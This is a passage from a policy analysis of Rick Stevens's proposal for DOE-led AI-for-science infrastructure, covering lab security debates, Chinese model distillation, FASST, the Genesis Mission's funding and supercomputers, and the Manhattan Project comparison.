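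Puglisi held a position between Barrasso's and Stevens's. In her written statement, CSET's *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, she warned that Chinese scientists must respond to their government's requests whatever their personal views. She wanted clearer reporting of foreign money, better enforcement, and controls that depended on how sensitive the research was. She said American counterintelligence was still set up "to fight the Soviets", looking for intelligence officers and direct military uses, while China was interested in research at earlier and earlier stages. But she also thought that shutting out foreign-born scientists would only help China, because the United States would lose their contributions.

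Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii was more worried about overreaction. She criticised the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from the first Trump administration, for pursuing researchers on "shoddy evidence". She said such cases drove the best minds elsewhere and exposed Asian Americans to abuse. All four were trying to protect the same research base, but disagreed mostly about whether the loss of secrets or of people was the greater danger.

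Congress has since barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless officials grant a waiver, under the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. Argonne is not a weapons laboratory, and MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reported that no such provisions prevent access to the other laboratories. Paul Dabbar, a former DOE under secretary for science, told senators in early 2025 that the department's rules left too much to the discretion of officials and laboratory staff. He wanted under secretaries to personally approve hiring and visits from high-risk countries.

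Senators Mike Lee, who chairs the energy committee, and Tom Cotton want to go further. They introduced a bill in March 2025 to deal with foreign access to the laboratories, but it had stalled in the committee by June 2026. Their letter to the energy secretary that month, published in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), gives DOE's figures for the 2025 fiscal year. Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits and held about 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

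The press release accuses them of "infiltrating" the laboratories to steal technology, but the figures count people and visits, not thefts. The figures show that the system Stevens defended was still largely in place two years later. It is unclear whether numbers have fallen since 2021, because Barrasso's figure of 4,000 may cover different categories.

Some of the risk also comes from what American researchers do. Kaushik, who opposed a blanket ban, counted at least 60 papers in 2024 that laboratory researchers had written with scientists from seven Chinese universities closely tied to the military. According to ExchangeMonitor, Lee has asked the directors of Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos about reports that researchers used supercomputers linked to China's armed forces. Stricter vetting of foreign employees would not address either problem.

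### The contest in late 2026

American companies have the strongest AI models in late 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

Sources disagree about how China has stayed so close. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers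 distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, China's position depends partly on American companies staying ahead, because a distilled model needs a stronger one to learn from. That would support Stevens's view that the United States leads but make the lead less valuable, since each advance helps the followers catch up. It would also change the security problem, because a company can distil a model by sending it large numbers of questions over the internet, without placing anyone in a laboratory. The senators' argument over visitors and employees does not address this, but keeping the most sensitive models in closed facilities, as Stevens proposed, would.

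A gap of some months between general-purpose models also measures only indirectly what Stevens wanted the United States to lead in. A Chinese materials laboratory with a slightly weaker model might still make faster progress than an American one if it had better robots, better data or more people who knew how to use them.

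## His case for federal investment in AI infrastructure

In his 2023 written testimony to the Senate, Stevens proposed that the government build the models, data collections, computers and workforce for AI in science together. DOE's Office of Science, its nuclear weapons agency (the NNSA) and its energy technology offices would jointly build the world's most powerful AI systems for science and technology. Companies and universities would join DOE's laboratories in a network of research clusters.

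The main product would be foundation models. Stevens expected a single science model could support hundreds or thousands of applications. Scientists everywhere could use some of the models, while others would stay at secure sites. The laboratories would pool their experimental results and simulation output to train the models. The programme would also pay for safety research and train more people who understood both AI and supercomputing. He gave no end date, though participants in the town halls behind the proposal had looked ten years ahead.

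His clearest numerical target was for AI chips to do 100 times as much work per watt within ten years, which means improving by about 58% a year, or doubling every 18 months. That is ambitious but believable. The fiftyfold gain that the laboratories sought in 2013 for exascale computing took about nine years, an average of 54% a year.

### Why commercial models would not be enough

Stevens anticipated the question of why the government couldn't just use systems like GPT-4. He thought researchers should use commercial models as much as possible, wherever these were the best tool and openness was not a problem. But he wanted the government to go beyond commercial models because of the laboratories' specialised data, their need for trustworthy results, and security.

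He wrote that commercial systems "will never be deeply trained" on the laboratories' data. "Never" now looks too strong, because OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA have signed agreements with DOE under the Genesis Mission, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Companies that join the mission's consortium are expected to contribute computing power, expertise or free use of their models, and in return they benefit from DOE's data and facilities.

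AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, is an earlier example of such a combination. The company trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that began at DOE's Brookhaven laboratory, and the work won a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold is a good argument for public spending on data, but a weaker one for government-built models. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, said that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

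Stevens's case is stronger for specialised models. IFP agrees that off-the-shelf language models won't be enough and that many Genesis projects will need custom ones, though it doubts that DOE should compete with industry in general AI tools.

Stevens argued that to trust a model, scientists running a reactor or analysing an experiment need to know what data it was trained on and be able to check its output at scale. Companies rarely disclose the training data of their best models, so an open model from the laboratories would help. But a model with known training data can still be wrong, and DOE could test a company's model as well as its own.

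Scientists haven't waited for a government model. In *SC'26 recap*, his notes on a supercomputing conference in Chicago, Lockwood (2026) reported that researchers had started running Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on supercomputers without being asked. Many computing centres hadn't expected this. Lockwood works for a technology vendor and was looking for news about AI, but he also described a Harvard study by Zheng and colleagues that measured the effects. It found that agents used file utilities 49 times as often as people did, which is harmless on a laptop but can slow down a machine that many people share. This supports Stevens's view that AI has to fit closely with the laboratories' equipment, although better rules and software around a commercial agent might be enough to achieve that.

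Security is his strongest reason, because weapons researchers can't send classified data to a company's servers. But a company can put a copy of its model inside a secure site. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would do this on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. The government then needs a secure machine and a contract, but not necessarily its own model. It also depends on a supplier that may change the product or the terms. A government model would avoid that dependence, though it would probably be less capable than the best commercial one.

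Stevens also argued that DOE was the right organisation to lead because it had computers, data, instruments and the largest scientific and mathematical workforce "under one organization". DOE is less unified than that suggests, since six offices supervise its 17 laboratories. IFP expects friction in DOE and Congress if some laboratories gain more than others from the Genesis Mission. DOE's large instruments and nuclear data are hard to match, but industry can easily match its computing budget. IFP put industry's investment in new AI data centres at over $100 billion, which is already a low figure for late 2026.

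The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Stevens had also watched companies build in months what took the laboratories years. He and his colleagues needed about 15 years to get from their first exascale plans to Frontier. If DOE can neither outspend companies nor build faster, it has good reason to work with them, and the programme that followed his proposal relies on them heavily.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

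FASST was the first attempt to turn these ideas into a programme, and Stevens was presenting it at conferences by September 2024. That month Senator Manchin described a bill that he and Senator Lisa Murkowski had introduced to authorise it. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), shows that the bill closely followed Stevens's testimony. The bill would have set up AI research hubs at the laboratories to develop foundation models for energy and national security, check the safety of new language models and assess security risks. Manchin argued that government research was still necessary because companies had no established market in fields such as nuclear security.

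Five technology companies, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise, AMD and Intel, wrote in support. They make supercomputers or the chips inside them, so they also stood to gain. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress did not pass it, and FASST never got beyond planning.

President Trump's order of November 2025 revived much of the idea as the Genesis Mission. DOE is building a platform that combines computers, data, AI models and robotic laboratories, and researchers are using AI to work on a list of national challenges. As head of the model-building consortium, Stevens helps run a program quite close to the one he proposed, but with far less certain funding.

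The Department of Energy (DOE) announced its first $320 million in awards in December 2025. In March 2026 it offered another $293 million, and its *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the programme's first anniversary reports more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October the programme had 297 projects at 369 institutions. The number of submissions shows strong demand, but scientists would also apply in large numbers if other grants were scarce.

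Most of the money comes from DOE's ordinary budget. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing, which would support the mission. Both chambers rejected that request, according to Wilkinson. A Senate draft in November allowed up to about $467.8 million for related work in three DOE offices. Congress had not passed a 2027 budget, and DOE was operating under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

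Outside DOE, around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Gil told Wilkinson that the programme was making good progress but "limited by funding". He called it a decade-long endeavour that could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said it also needed a bipartisan law, without which a later president could end it as easily as Trump created it.

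### Equinox and Solstice

The largest machines planned for the programme are at Argonne, Stevens's own laboratory. In October 2025 DOE announced that NVIDIA and Oracle would help build two AI supercomputers there. Equinox would have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training, and Solstice would have 100,000. NVIDIA (2025) promised a combined 2,200 exaflops of AI performance.

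That works out at 20 petaflops per chip, a theoretical maximum for very low-precision arithmetic, so comparing it with Aurora's measured score on an AI benchmark is misleading. Even so, 100,000 modern GPUs would give scientists far more capacity for AI than they have now.

Argonne National Laboratory said that researchers would use the machines to train large models for open science and to run AI agents, and that it was preparing thousands of scientists to work with them. DOE described a new arrangement in which government and industry share the investment and the computing power. The companies will probably use part of the capacity, then, but the announcement did not include a figure for their share.

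It is also unclear who will pay. E&E News reported in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* that DOE gave no cost for the project and no delivery date for Solstice. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on large computers, also found the source of Solstice's funding unclear. Without this information, nobody outside the project can judge whether taxpayers are getting a bargain.

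Equinox appears to be late. NVIDIA expected it to be available in the first half of 2026, but in June 2026 Argonne National Laboratory's web page *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". In November DOE reported that the mission had deployed its first AI supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge. Lux came online in less than a year, which is good evidence that a laboratory can move quickly with the right partners, although the apparent delay to Equinox suggests that not every partnership will be as fast.

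### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

The mission's critics worry that it will grow at the expense of other science. IFP reported that most of the funding comes from DOE's regular appropriations, including the Office of Science's budget of around $8 billion a year, or from money that laboratories set aside for their own research. Congress provided $265 million in new money in 2025, with $150 million for civilian AI for science and $115 million for the NNSA. Even if all of it went to DOE's first two funding rounds, it would cover less than half of their $613 million.

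Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis in a November 2026 interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The original challenges came largely from projects that the laboratories were already running, which supports him. A fusion scientist whose project now has a Genesis label has not lost any money. But to the extent that this explains the budget, the mission is adding less new research than its announcements suggest. Where the work is new and Congress hasn't funded it separately, something else has to shrink or go without an increase.

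In July 2026, while the government was promoting the $5 billion in pledges, the White House's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argued that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work.

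This matters for Stevens's argument because AI needs other research to learn from. IFP pointed out that some fields still lack the data or instruments AI would need, and that small early grants from DOE contributed to advances such as AlphaFold. Paying for AI by cutting the experiments that produce new data would weaken the advantage Stevens thought DOE had over companies.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

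Stevens asked for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project but named no sum. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. The table compares that figure with what the government and companies have proposed or promised since.

| Programme or pledge | Amount | Share of $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| FASST bill, over five years | $12 billion | 34% |
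| White House request for the DOE office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 3.4% |
| Senate draft for Genesis-related work, 2027 | up to $0.47 billion | 1.3% |
| DOE's first two Genesis funding rounds | $0.61 billion | 1.8% |
| Other help from companies | $2.5 billion | 7% |
| Pledges by federal agencies | over $5 billion | 14% |

These amounts cover different periods and may overlap, so they can't simply be added up, but none comes close to what the Manhattan Project spent. At the rate in the Senate draft, DOE would need about 75 years to spend that much. Even the rejected White House request, repeated every year for a decade, would come to only a third of it.

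Comparing dollar costs also understates the wartime effort, because the economy was much smaller then. At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of annual national output. The same share today would be more than $120 billion a year, which only the largest AI companies could consider spending.

Stevens's description suggests a project smaller than the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. He wrote that leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers. His network would have included many groups, but it is hard to see how they would add up to anything near the wartime total. He also gave senators no budget when he invoked the Manhattan Project in 2023, whereas in 2013 he had given a cost and a date for the exascale machine, so people could later check his judgement.

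Genesis differs from the Manhattan Project in its number of goals as well as its funding. IFP objected that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26", and DOE has since raised the number of Genesis challenges to 33. They range from fusion and particle physics to the construction of buildings. IFP wanted DOE to choose a handful with results that the public could check, such as building nuclear reactors in half the time and cutting their operating costs by more than half.

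The objection also applies to Stevens's proposal, since he wanted AI to help with everything from chemistry to the electricity grid. He could fairly reply that one set of models and computers can serve many fields, just as one supercomputer does. But building a shared platform is a different job from cleaning up nuclear waste or redesigning the grid, and IFP doubted that DOE could do both well without more resources.

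The exascale programme is a better precedent. It served dozens of sciences, but it had a required speed and a power limit, so everyone could tell whether it had succeeded. "The world's most powerful AI systems" for science is a much looser target, particularly when companies release stronger models every few months. The wartime government also had no better-funded private industry racing to build the same thing. Stevens's wartime comparison works best as a call for urgency, which is how he used it in 2026, and is least useful for deciding how much to spend.

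### What Argonne stands to gain

Argonne has already benefited from the kind of spending that Stevens recommends. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that DOE's first Genesis awards included $30 million for his consortium, a small sum compared with the laboratory's budget. Equinox and Solstice matter more because these large computers will bring staff, users and influence for years to the part of Argonne that Stevens directs.

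This doesn't make him wrong, and few people know as much about what such a programme involves. He helped to plan the exascale machines and has tried to train scientific models on them. He also told senators that researchers should use commercial AI wherever it was the best tool, which doesn't obviously serve his laboratory.

His experience is most useful on practical questions, such as how long a model takes to train or what state the laboratories' data are in. It is less useful on whether DOE should build a model it could buy, or whether the next billion dollars should go to AI rather than to a telescope or a university grant. He has an interest in the answers to those questions, as do the companies that sell computers and models to DOE. Congress would do better to ask people who gain nothing either way, and to make the laboratories publish what each machine costs, who uses it and how their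 models compare with commercial ones.
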